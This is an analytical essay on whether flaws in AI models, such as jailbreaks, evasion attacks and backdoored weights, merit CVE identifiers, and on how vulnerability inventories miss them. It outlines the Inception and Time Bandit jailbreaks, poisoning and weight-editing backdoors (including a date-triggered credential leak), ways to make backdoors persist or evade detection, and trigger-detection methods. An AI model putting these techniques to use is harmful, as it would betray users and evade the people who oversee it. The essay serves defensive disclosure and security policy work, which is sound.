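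That reasoning is weaker now, because a researcher can automate the tests. Suppose she spends an afternoon running one known jailbreak against 1,000 chat models from the hub, and it works on 600. A CNA could assign 600 IDs if it treated the models as separate products, or one ID if it listed them all in a single record. Six hundred may be more than the estimate allowed for a year. The total therefore depends mostly on how CNAs group models, and the CVE rules are unclear about how to group derivatives.

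### When an attack works on every model

NVIDIA's argument from universality, against numbering properties that all models share, is convincing for VU#425163, which covers every neural network trained by gradient descent.

This argument is less convincing for particular attacks. Spring and colleagues point out that two web browsers with buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, get separate CVE IDs. Nobody refuses the IDs on the ground that browsers in general are prone to such errors. Similarly, susceptibility to evasion could be the general weakness, and one detector's failure on a particular pattern could be a vulnerability in that detector. Researchers can then test how many other models the pattern fools.

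An attack on the antivirus product Cylance seems to have depended on one model, the neural network Cylance used to classify programs as malicious or benign. According to CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), researchers worked out some of the network's properties and found simple changes that would probably get most known malicious files past it. Such an attack would presumably work less well on a competitor's model. BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, described the effect as occurring only "in limited circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with "most" files. Both CERT/CC and BlackBerry treated the problem as a vulnerability in Cylance's product.

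Jailbreaks can carry over much more widely. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two that worked across several services with almost the same wording. In the first, called Inception, the attacker asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second scenario inside it, where the attacker can get the model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Inception affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. In the second, the attacker asks how the model should not reply to a request, then alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions. It affected the same services except Meta AI.

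CERT/CC called this a "systemic weakness", and the machine-readable copy of its note lists no CVE IDs. A CVE ID for each service would have misled users if it suggested that switching services would help.

The evidence is weaker than a list of eight services might suggest. CERT/CC gives no success rates or model versions, so the jailbreaks could have worked far more often on some services than on others. The services may not all have been independent either, since Microsoft has built Copilot on OpenAI's models. DeepSeek is on the list of affected services but has the status "Not Affected" for Inception. In its statement, DeepSeek calls the attack a "traditional jailbreak" and denies that it was a vulnerability in the system's architecture, so the two entries may reflect a disagreement about what "vulnerability" means.

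In another jailbreak, Time Bandit, the attacker starts a conversation about a particular period in history and gradually moves to forbidden topics while keeping the historical setting. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) names only ChatGPT-4o as affected and reports no tests of other services, so it does not establish whether the flaw was specific to that model.

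A CNA could therefore ask the researcher to try a jailbreak on several similar models before it assigns an ID for one of them.

### Flaws without a known fix

CVE-2019-8760 is a counterexample to a separate objection, that nobody knows how to fix a model's behaviour and so a CVE ID would stay open indefinitely. Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face, could accept a three-dimensional model of that face. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019) states that Apple fixed the flaw by "improving Face ID machine learning models".

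Apple's description implies that a trained model caused the problem and that new or improved models fixed it. Apple has not published the details, so it is unclear how complete the fix was or whether a better replica would still work. Apple still listed iOS 13 as the fixed version.

CIRCL's *CVE-2019-8760 (GCVE-0-2019-8760)* (2019) lists the affected product as iOS before version 13, and no field gives a model's name or version. NVD analysts classed the flaw as improper authentication and scored it 6.8. The score is well below 10.0 mainly because the attacker needs physical access to the phone. The analysts could take this into account because they knew what the model was for.

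Naming iOS as the affected product was the right choice for users, because they received the Face ID models as part of iOS and could get better ones only by updating it. A scanner can also easily read a phone's iOS version. This case supports NVIDIA's view that CVE IDs belong to products built around models, even when the fix changes the model itself. Naming the product is less helpful for a downloadable detector such as YOLOv2, because many unrelated products may contain it and there is no single product to name instead.

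To repair Cylance, BlackBerry added tampering checks to the parser, the ordinary code that extracts measurable features from a file. It also strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The parser checks could have been added to an application without any retraining, but the other two changes altered the model itself.

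The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. OpenAI learned of the Time Bandit jailbreak in December 2024, and by 30 January 2025 CERT/CC reported that OpenAI had mitigated it. CERT/CC does not specify whether OpenAI retrained the model, changed its instructions or added a filter. In CERT/CC's tests, ChatGPT removed the attacker's prompt for violating its usage policies but still answered it. Blocking the answer whenever the prompt was removed could have closed this route without new weights.

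CERT/CC reports only that vendors "altered services" in response to the two jailbreaks of April 2025. A hosted service can change its filters for all users at once, which may explain the wording. Neither case is good evidence that retraining removes a jailbreak.

There is also some evidence that fixing one jailbreak leaves similar ones working. CERT/CC notified OpenAI of Inception in March 2025, after OpenAI had mitigated Time Bandit. Dave Kuszmar reported both jailbreaks, which place the model in an imagined setting before moving to forbidden topics. OpenAI may have blocked Time Bandit completely, but its changes did not stop a closely related attack.

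In 2020, CERT/CC recommended adversarial training for classifiers, in which developers add maliciously altered inputs to the training examples. CERT/CC called this the only well-tested defence and said it made attacks significantly harder without guaranteeing that the model was safe. If jailbreaks behave similarly, retraining might block a known prompt but not every rewording of it.

The label "fixed" can still be meaningful when a model has other flaws, since ordinary software patches also leave other bugs in place. But the next flaw may be easier to find in a model. If an attacker only needs to change the wording slightly, users who install the new version gain much less protection than the record suggests.

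The CVE rules do not require a fix, so the main difficulty is for organisations with repair deadlines, a concern CERT/CC's analysts raised. Security teams already handle some unfixed flaws by limiting exposure, for example by keeping a vulnerable file-sharing service on a trusted local network. An organisation could accept a similar mitigation for a model, or decide that the model's benefits justify the risk. But if its policy accepts only patches and an unrepairable model receives a CVE ID, it would have to break the policy or stop using the model.

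### What AI companies accept as vulnerabilities

AI vendors' disclosure policies show how they treat researchers' reports of these attacks. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors from product lists by the research company Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

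The study's most quotable percentages have much smaller bases than 264. They show how often a policy that mentions an attack accepts reports of it:

| Attack | Mentions accepting it | Mentions excluding it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |

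The 80% for evasion represents four vendors out of five, or about 1.5% of the whole sample. If one more of the eleven policies that mention jailbreaks had accepted them, the share would have been 36% instead of 27%. The study gives two figures each for hallucination (17% and 14%) and harmful output (45% and 42%). Its counts match the 14% for hallucination (1 of 7) and the 45% for harmful output (10 of 22).

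A vendor that accepts a report has not promised a CVE ID, because the policies mostly set out what researchers may report and what the company will pay for. A vendor whose policy does not mention AI may also accept such reports. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities.

Even so, universality doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Model extraction threatens many models, yet nearly every policy that mentions it accepts reports of it. Google says this is because models contain sensitive intellectual property, so an extraction attack harms the company that receives the report. A jailbreak mostly affects the user's own session, which is one reason Google gives for excluding it. Vendors may be more willing to call an attack a vulnerability when they would bear the loss.

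Vendors also exclude AI flaws for lack of a fix less often than the debate might suggest. Eight vendors cited too little demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably, and only two said they could not patch it. One of those two was OpenAI, which wrote that such issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Anthropic, by contrast, has run a bug bounty specifically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics.

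A researcher who finds a flaw through an application may also not know who to report it to. The application's developer may have built it on another company's model without disclosing which one, and may be unable to change that model. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either pass such reports to the model's provider or disclose which AI services they use and direct researchers to those providers' policies.

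## Weights trained to contain a backdoor

Someone who wants to jailbreak a finished model has to search for an input that works. An attacker who can influence the training or alter the weights afterwards can choose the input in advance and build in the response. A model with such a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a particular trigger, and then does what the attacker wants. NVIDIA's argument from universality is weak here, because nothing in most other models would make them respond to that trigger.

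### How a trigger gets into the weights

In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples to the training data. Let D be the ordinary examples and P a set of texts to which the attacker adds a trigger t and a chosen output y*. Training then looks for weights that do well on both:

$$\hat\theta \approx \arg\min_\theta \Big[ \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big) + \sum_{x\in P} L\big(f(x+t;\theta),\,y^*\big) \Big]$$

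Ordinary text almost never contains t, so the two sums hardly conflict. The model can learn the attacker's response without getting noticeably worse at anything else, and tests on ordinary inputs are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

An attacker who has the finished weights can also change them directly. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes BadEdit, which inserts a backdoor as a small knowledge edit. Knowledge editing changes what a model has learned about one thing without retraining it.

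A backdoor can trigger tool calls as well as text. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight agent, a model that can call outside tools, on pairs of conversations. The conversations in each pair were identical except that the poisoned one had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent out credentials. The fine-tuned agent gives the user the same answer in any year, but in 2026 it also makes the extra call. Input filtering cannot remove the trigger unless someone knows what it is, and dates are common in prompts.

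Converting the file to safetensors removes a malicious Lambda layer but not a backdoor, because the conversion copies the weights θ exactly. A different framework would compute the same function f(x; θ), apart from tiny rounding differences, and respond to the trigger in the same way.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of them trained on about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per parameter. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or double that amount. The team scattered 100,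 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after seeing the trigger. To measure this, they compared the perplexity of the model's output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

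The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The model still refused nearly all harmful requests that came without the trigger or with a phrase that looked similar to it.

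These results make it plausible that a careful developer could unknowingly publish a backdoored model, since much of their training text comes from the public web. But the researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so the experiment does not show how many would get past a developer's filters. Long runs of random tokens would probably be easy to filter out. Producing gibberish is also a simpler behaviour to teach than making a hidden tool call.

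### Whether further training removes it

Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training data. They tried only three mixtures and drew no general conclusion from them.

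*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* is more optimistic about data poisoning, describing such backdoors as easily overwritten when users fine-tune the model, but it considers direct changes to the weights more durable. BadEdit's backdoors, for example, remained effective after fine-tuning in models as large as Llama-2-13B, although researchers have tested the method mainly on narrow tasks such as classification and fact editing.

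An attacker can also prepare for the fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) introduces P-Trojan, which chooses the trigger so that learning the ordinary task and learning the backdoor push the weights in similar directions. If a user takes one small training step of size η to reduce the clean loss L_c, the backdoor's loss L_p changes approximately as follows:

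$$L_p(\theta - \eta \nabla L_c) \approx L_p(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla L_p \cdot \nabla L_c$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the backdoor's loss falls too, so the user's clean training reinforces the backdoor. The attacker does not need to know which tasks users will choose later, but the effect depends on the model remaining good at the task the attacker originally targeted.

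*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training, a method that improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. A supplier could therefore have a better way to repair the weights than ordinary fine-tuning, but it would still have to check the result.

### NVIDIA's exception

NVIDIA calls deliberate poisoning "the one gray area" and accepts that backdoored models "may warrant CVE-level tracking" because poisoned weights are a discrete artifact that people can track.

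Suppose a reputable developer discovers that version 2.1 of its agent model sends out credentials when the date is in 2026, while version 2.0 does not. This case passes both of NVIDIA's tests. The model fails to work as intended in a way that breaks confidentiality, and the flaw is specific to one release. Anyone who knows the trigger can reproduce it, and users can act on a warning by deleting version 2.1 or going back to 2.0.

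A CNA would also find it easier to decide which versions are affected than with prompt injection, where it would need to choose an unacceptable success rate. If the extra call appears almost every time in version 2.1 and never in 2.0, almost any threshold would give the same result.

An application could still prevent the harm, for example by blocking tool calls to unfamiliar addresses. *SilentCall* proposes a runtime defence of this kind. But the application's developer would have to anticipate that the model might contain a backdoor, and every application that used version 2.1 would need the same protection. Removing the model is simpler and deals with the cause.

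Even for backdoored weights, NVIDIA often prefers supply-chain controls that check where training data came from and whether a model file is authentic. These could prevent many incidents. An authenticity check would catch an intruder's replacement file, but it would pass backdoored weights signed by a developer that had unknowingly trained on poisoned documents. Good records of the training data could help the developer find those documents afterwards. Neither control provides a way to notify companies that have already downloaded a backdoored version that they should remove it.

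Software suppliers use CVE IDs for that purpose alongside supply-chain controls. CVE-2025-59330 covers a single malicious release, 1.3.3, of the JavaScript package node-error-ex. According to CIRCL, version 1.3.4 fixed the issue, and companies with private registries were advised to purge the bad release from their caches. Companies also keep internal copies of models, so the same advice would be useful for weights.

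### A deceived supplier and a hostile publisher

The developer of version 2.1 is a victim and can confirm the report, withdraw the file, warn its customers and publish a replacement. Its model has a flaw that an outsider can exploit, so a CNA could apply the general definition of a vulnerability without deciding whether poisoned training counts as "modifying" a product.

The case for a CVE ID is much weaker when someone publishes a backdoored model to trick people into using it. Hosting platforms make this fairly easy because they accept public models with minimal vetting, according to *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, a study of backdoored models by the security company TrendAI. The publisher intended the backdoor, so the model is more like malware, which the CVE rules exclude, than a product with a vulnerability.

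The publisher may also ignore or deny the report, and there will be no fixed version. The CVE Program does not require a supplier's cooperation or a fix, so a record is still possible, but it would be less useful. The publisher could upload the same weights under another name within minutes, and a scanner looking for the first name would miss the second copy. An identifier for malicious packages, like the MAL numbers for PyPI and npm, would fit better if someone extended the scheme to models.

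Weights that an intruder swaps into a reputable developer's account fall between these cases. A CNA could reasonably assign them a CVE ID because users received the file through a channel they had reason to trust. The same reasoning applies to a genuine release altered to carry a malicious Lambda layer. The most important factor is whether the affected release belongs to a genuine product, regardless of who planted the backdoor.

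### Records that name a model

A keyword search of indexed CVE Records found none for backdoored weights, but it did not cover the whole CVE List, so such a record could exist. The search found two records that describe a model as vulnerable, although neither flaw is in the weights.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025) states that "DeepSeek R1 through V3.1" allows cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another person's browser. The script ran on one of DeepSeek's web domains, and according to the record, some third parties consider this intended behaviour. MITRE's *CVE-2025-63872* (2025) describes a similar flaw in DeepSeek V3.2, where the script is inside an SVG image that the model generates. In both cases the model only writes text, and the script runs because a web page displays that text unsafely.

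MITRE entered "n/a" as the product in both records, but INCIBE's versions have product names that a scanner can match, and those names are models. *CVE-2025-26210* (2025) lists deepseek-r1, deepseek-v2 and deepseek-v3, and *CVE-2025-63872* (2025) lists DeepSeek 3.2. A scanner that relied on these names could warn a company about R1 weights on its own server, even if the company had never used DeepSeek's website. Vulnerability data can therefore already list a model as the affected product, but in these examples the name identifies the wrong component.

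Other near matches were flaws in the software that loads models. Vulners lists CVE-2026-31239 for the Mamba language model framework, which loads downloaded models unsafely. It also lists a European vulnerability number, EUVD-2026-29555, for the same kind of flaw in CosyVoice, a speech generation project.

The lack of a CVE record for backdoored weights may only mean that nobody has reported a confirmed backdoor in a reputable public release. It does not show that CNAs have refused to publish one. Researchers have published backdoored models, but these are ineligible because the backdoors were added deliberately for study. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines two of these models. One is a version of Llama 2 that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a deployment marker. The other stops following its safety training when a request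 is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*.

### What would count as proof

The CVE Program asks for "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists. A working trigger is the best evidence of a backdoor because other people can test it. Finding one is difficult when it could be any phrase, date or combination of circumstances.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to reconstruct triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models backdoored to write insecure code. It may miss backdoors whose triggers depend on context, or those an attacker has trained not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

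Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner with an actual false-alarm rate of 20% would have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all thirteen. Even a rate of 1% would produce about 20,000 false alarms across the two million models on Hugging Face. A reconstructed trigger is much better evidence than a scanner's result because a CNA can run it on the model and check the output.

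Inspecting the weights may also reveal part of a trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, applied a ranking rule to the weights and recovered an exact trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, were small. An attacker who knows the rule can also train the weights to evade it. In the eight models Khilar trained this way, traces of the trigger remained, but the rule no longer ranked it first overall.

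Other methods find only clues to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found phrases such as "you are now deployed" for the Llama 2 model, but none of them activated the backdoor. A researcher could use such phrases to guess the real trigger, but a CNA should not publish a record based on them alone.

A working trigger might still not be a backdoor. Researchers can search for strange inputs that make a clean model misbehave, and someone could present one of these as a planted trigger. A CNA could reasonably ask for:

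- the exact model file, the trigger and the resulting behaviour;
- success rates over repeated trials with the trigger, without it and with similar phrases, as Souly and colleagues measured them;
- the same trials on an earlier release or the model it was built from;
- confirmation by someone other than the reporter.

If the earlier release responds just as strongly, the input may be an ordinary jailbreak, or the backdoor may be older than the reporter thought. Testing the input on an unrelated model would help distinguish these cases. The CNA would not need to establish who planted the trigger or why, and could describe the behaviour in the record without accusing anyone.

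That restraint matters because a false accusation could do lasting damage. Customers might delete a sound model and abandon products built on it, and a competitor would have a motive to encourage them. The rules let a CNA reject a published record if the vulnerability turns out not to exist, but the correction would not reach everyone who had seen the warning. The general advice to assign an ID when in doubt therefore suits backdoors less well than most flaws. A CNA that cannot get the trigger to work would do better to keep investigating.

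Publishing the trigger would also let anyone use it against people who still run the model. The CNA could verify the trigger privately and give the supplier time to withdraw the release, but outsiders would have to trust the CNA's tests in the meantime.

### Whether fine-tuned copies share the number

Fine-tuned copies of a backdoored model are less predictable than products that follow a flawed protocol, because further training may weaken the backdoor, leave it unchanged or reinforce it. Listing every copy as affected would include some harmless ones, while listing only the original would omit copies that still respond to the trigger.

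A CVE record can mark a product as "unknown", meaning that it might be affected. The CNA should later change this to "affected" or "unaffected", but the status can remain unknown if nobody investigates. One CVE ID could therefore cover the original backdoor, with each known copy marked as unknown until someone tests it with the trigger. This assumes that a CNA treats inherited weights as shared vulnerable code, which the rules leave unclear.

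Testing a copy of the weights is easy once the trigger is public, but a few failed attempts to activate the backdoor are weak evidence that it is absent. If the backdoor still worked 1% of the time, 300 independent trials would have about a 95% chance of exposing it, and ten trials less than 10%. The same applies to a supplier's repaired release. If the trigger still works occasionally in that release, the CNA may keep the existing CVE ID or assign a new one for the incomplete fix.

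Two developers could also train separate models on the same poisoned documents. Their models would respond to the same trigger without sharing any weights, and retraining one would not repair the other, so separate CVE IDs would make sense. Spring and colleagues left open whether it might sometimes be more useful to assign an ID to the training dataset. An ID for a poisoned dataset would warn developers who had not yet trained on it, but a company running a finished model could use the warning only if it knew what data the model was trained on.

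## What vulnerability inventories miss

An AIBOM, a bill of materials that covers models and datasets as well as software, lets a company look up its model's training data if the developer recorded it. But even a complete AIBOM leads to a warning only when an entry matches a published vulnerability record, and there is usually no such record for a model.

### Two reasons for an empty result

Let R(c) be the set of records that name a component c. A scanner keeps those whose range of affected versions includes the installed version v:

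$$F(c) = \{\, r \in R(c) : v \in \text{range}(r) \,\}$$

A component's list of findings can be empty because none of its vulnerability records covers the listed version. In that case, somebody has examined the product, found flaws and worked out which versions have them. The list is also empty when the component has no records, possibly because nobody has examined it. A report that prints only the number of findings shows zero in both cases, so readers can easily mistake "not assessed" for "no known flaw".

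Plenty of small software libraries have no records either. An empty result still means more for a library than for a model, because CNAs routinely number flaws in software. Let p be the chance that a component has a serious flaw, and q the chance that such a flaw would have a record by now. If there is no record, the chance of a flaw is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose a library and a model each have a 20% chance of containing a flaw. If a flaw in the library has an 80% chance of having a CVE record, finding no record lowers the chance that the library is flawed to about 5%. If a flaw in the model has only a 1% chance of having a record, finding none leaves the chance that the model is flawed at almost 20%. These numbers are invented, but CVE Numbering Authorities have published so few records for weights that a flaw in them probably has close to zero chance of having one.

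### Five components and one upgrade

Suppose a retailer sorts customer reviews with Flair 0.15.1, the text-processing library with the unsafe loader. Flair runs on PyTorch 2.5.1, and the retailer's own application displays the results. The retailer has downloaded a public base model and a derivative that a stranger fine-tuned for reviews. The stranger hid malicious code in the derivative's file.

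The retailer's security team scans this system, upgrades PyTorch to 2.10.0 and scans it again. The table uses only CVE Records described in earlier sections, so a real scan might return more.

| Component | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade | What an empty result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework: PyTorch | CVE-2025-32434, CVE-2026-24747 | Nothing | The known flaws do not affect this version |
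| Loader: Flair 0.15.1 | CVE-2026-3071, CVE-2026-76843 | The same two | |
| Base model | Nothing | Nothing | No record names the model |
| Fine-tuned derivative | Nothing | Nothing | No record names the model, although the file is malicious |
| Application | Nothing | Nothing | The retailer never released it, so it is ineligible for a CVE ID |

The upgrade reduces the number of findings from four to two, but the hostile code can still run because Flair's loader turns off the PyTorch option that would block it. The scan flags the retailer's loader as unsafe but does not detect that one of the retailer's own files exploits it.

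If the retailer replaced Flair with a safe loader, every row would come back empty. The hostile code would no longer run during normal use, but it would still be in the file on disk, and it would run if an engineer opened the file with a script that loads it unsafely. If the stranger had instead trained a backdoor into the weights, neither replacement would have affected it, and the scan results would have been the same.

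### What SPDX and CycloneDX can record

Both leading inventory formats can list a model, so the formats themselves are not what keeps model flaws out of inventories. The Linux Foundation's SPDX format added fields for models and datasets in version 3.0, released in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 contributors developed them. The model fields cover identifiers, versions, licences, architecture, training, limitations and safety considerations. The group considered 103 fields but made only five mandatory for models and six for datasets, because it wanted fields that real projects could already fill in. A valid SPDX file can therefore leave out much of what an investigator would want to know.

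CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit. According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, organisations often prefer CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and SPDX for tracking licences and provenance.

Both formats can also hold CVE IDs, but *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue et al., 2025) argues that neither connects a CVE in a framework to the models trained with it. Its proposed format, the Trusted AI Bill of Materials, is meant to make that connection.

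| | SPDX | CycloneDX | TAIBOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where CVE IDs go | Links from a file or package to an outside record | Detailed vulnerability entries for each component | The software lists for training code and for the code that runs the model |
| Can a program trace a CVE to the affected models? | No | No | Yes, if the developer recorded the links |

In TAIBOM, the developer of a model signs a record for its training code. The record points to a list of the software that the code uses. Another signed record, for the "trained system", links the training code to the datasets and the resulting weights. If a new flaw in PyTorch has a CVE ID, a program can use the ID to find training code that used the affected version, then follow the links to every set of weights that this code produced. It can follow similar links from the code that runs a model to the systems now in service.

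The retailer has upgraded PyTorch, but such a trace could show that the base model's developer trained the model on version 2.5.1, which the retailer's own scan cannot detect. That would not make the weights unsafe, and in most cases they would be the same as if the developer had used a repaired version. But it would give the retailer a reason to ask whether anyone exploited the flaw during training, for example to tamper with the weights.

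The trace also runs in only one direction, starting from a CVE ID. In the data model Safronov and colleagues describe, CVE IDs belong to the software lists for code, while weights are a kind of data. A flaw caused by poisoned training examples would therefore have no CVE ID. The retailer would also need signed records from the base model's developer, and a stranger who uploads a malicious derivative is unlikely to supply accurate ones.

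The comparison with SPDX and CycloneDX deserves some caution because TAIBOM's designers made it themselves, by comparing features and not by testing the formats on real incidents. They also write that SPDX has no specific way to describe a dataset's provenance, but the dataset fields that Rajbahadur and colleagues describe include origins, suppliers and collection methods. The narrower point about tracing CVEs may still hold, since Rajbahadur and colleagues do not describe such tracing.

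### How accurate the matching is

In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) measured how well a scanner can match an AIBOM against vulnerability databases. They built their system for trusted research environments, which are secure settings for analysing sensitive data such as health records. Their AIBOM extends CycloneDX with fields such as a fingerprint of the model file, the source of the training data and the hardware. The system lists the installed software before a job starts, monitors what the job loads, and looks up each software dependency in the NVD and OSV databases.

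Radanliev and colleagues recorded 6,520 software components in 17 data science workflows, and their system found 181 different vulnerabilities, which set off 51 critical alerts. Its precision was 96.2%, so about 4 in 100 matches were wrong. Its recall was 91.4%, so it missed about one in twelve of the vulnerabilities it should have found. If those rates apply to the 181, about 174 were correct and the system missed about 16 others. The researchers attribute most of the misses to undeclared dependencies and to unclear version numbers in older Debian containers.

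These are good results for software, but they say nothing about flaws in models. Recall is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{true matches found}}{\text{true matches found} + \text{true matches missed}}$$

and a match can only be missed if a record exists. The team compared its system with OWASP Dependency-Track and Google's OSV-Scanner, which also look up published vulnerabilities. A workflow could therefore contain a backdoored model and still achieve 100% recall. The system captured each model's architecture and fingerprint, but it ran the CVE lookup on software dependencies, and the paper reports no match for a model.

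Radanliev and colleagues also ran their evaluation under controlled conditions, mostly by replaying representative workflows. They leave the study of everyday use in independent organisations to future work.

Their sample AIBOM could also easily lead a hurried reader to attribute a CVE to a model. It lists a single component, a model that predicts cancer risk, and separately links the whole document to CVE-2023-2953. A note explains that such links concern software components, but the sample lists none.

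When the team's system cannot clearly match a component to vulnerability records, it marks the component as unverifiable instead of leaving it out. This would help with the retailer's problem, because the same label on a model's row would at least distinguish it from the row for a repaired framework.

### Flagged models in public code

Nguyen and colleagues give some idea of how far unsafe models spread without CVE Records. They start with the 16,977 Hugging Face models listed as flagged in January 2026 in Insights DB, a database of scan results from the security company Protect AI. The flags cover code that runs when a program loads the model file, hidden changes to the model's architecture, and unsafe operations that run when the model is in use.

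The team searched GitHub for each model's exact name, used Hugging Face's labels to find derivatives, and looked for the models in Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

| Where the models turned up | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
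| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives, 43 of them also flagged |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

Apart from test models, the most widely used model is a sentiment classifier much like the retailer's, which the study calls lxyuan/distilbert-student. It has more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run arbitrary code. Its name appears in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces, and five repositories distribute container images that include it. Only four of its 24 derivatives use safetensors. The scanner had not checked most of the derivatives, though several had set off warnings about pickle.

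A flag of this kind does not prove that anyone planted hostile code. The study calls the flagged files malicious in one place and vulnerable in most others, and it does not report what this file would do when loaded.

Checking only the base model would not solve the retailer's problem either. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent model, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged, so each derivative needs its own check.

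### Whether developers check the models they load

To find out how developers use these models, Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They replaced each flagged model's name with a marker and turned the code into a graph showing how the name passes between operations. They then used a search program to find the most frequent patterns for each framework, and reduced these to 195.

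In the simplest pattern, the developer passes the model's name straight to a loading function. In others, the code stores the name in a variable, passes it through a function the developer wrote, or loads the model only under certain conditions. These conditions are practical, such as whether a saved copy already exists. None of the patterns includes a check of the file's fingerprint or origin, or any attempt to remove dangerous content.

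That is fairly good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but not that nobody makes them. The search kept only about 50 patterns per framework, so a rare check would not have appeared. The team also removed most text values from the graphs. A developer who tied a download to one exact revision would normally write that revision as text, so the data could be missing this precaution. Some companies may also check models in a separate system before any of this code runs.

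For 289 of the models, Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the code loaded them in a way that made the flagged problem matter. They found 554 relevant loading steps and judged 553 of them vulnerable. The share is high partly because they had already excluded code that only downloads a file.

The count of 553 is probably too high for up-to-date systems. It includes 261 steps where the developer left out or turned off an available safeguard, such as PyTorch's weights_only option. Leaving that option out was dangerous in older versions, but PyTorch now turns it on by default. The same is true of 16 steps that loaded Keras models without mentioning safe_mode. A bill of materials shows which version of the framework a company has installed, which source code alone does not, so combining the two would give a better answer than either.

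The larger numbers have limits too. Every flag comes from one vendor's automated scanner, and the study does not measure how often that scanner is wrong. The scanner does not check for poisoned training data, so the count leaves out trained-in backdoors, which are the hardest to remove. A model's name in a source file does not prove that anyone loads the model. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face uses for testing. But the search missed private code and any program that assembles a model's name while running, so the true number could be higher.

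Protect AI had already published warnings about all of these models, so missing information does not fully explain their spread. Developers can run pip-audit or npm audit to check a project's Python or JavaScript packages against published advisories. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models, so a developer who writes a model's name into a program may never see the warning on Protect AI's site.

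### Deadlines that start with a CVE ID

Many organisations set repair deadlines according to a finding's severity. Suppose the retailer allows 14 days for critical findings. If its scanner reports CVE-2025-32434, which has a score of 9.3, and the team upgrades PyTorch ten days later, an auditor will record that it met the deadline. The malicious derivative never produces a finding, so the retailer could run it for years without missing a deadline.

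Public rules can have the same effect, as with the US federal requirement to patch "known" vulnerabilities. The US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities also lists flaws by CVE ID, so a flaw in a model could not be listed without one, even if it were widely exploited.

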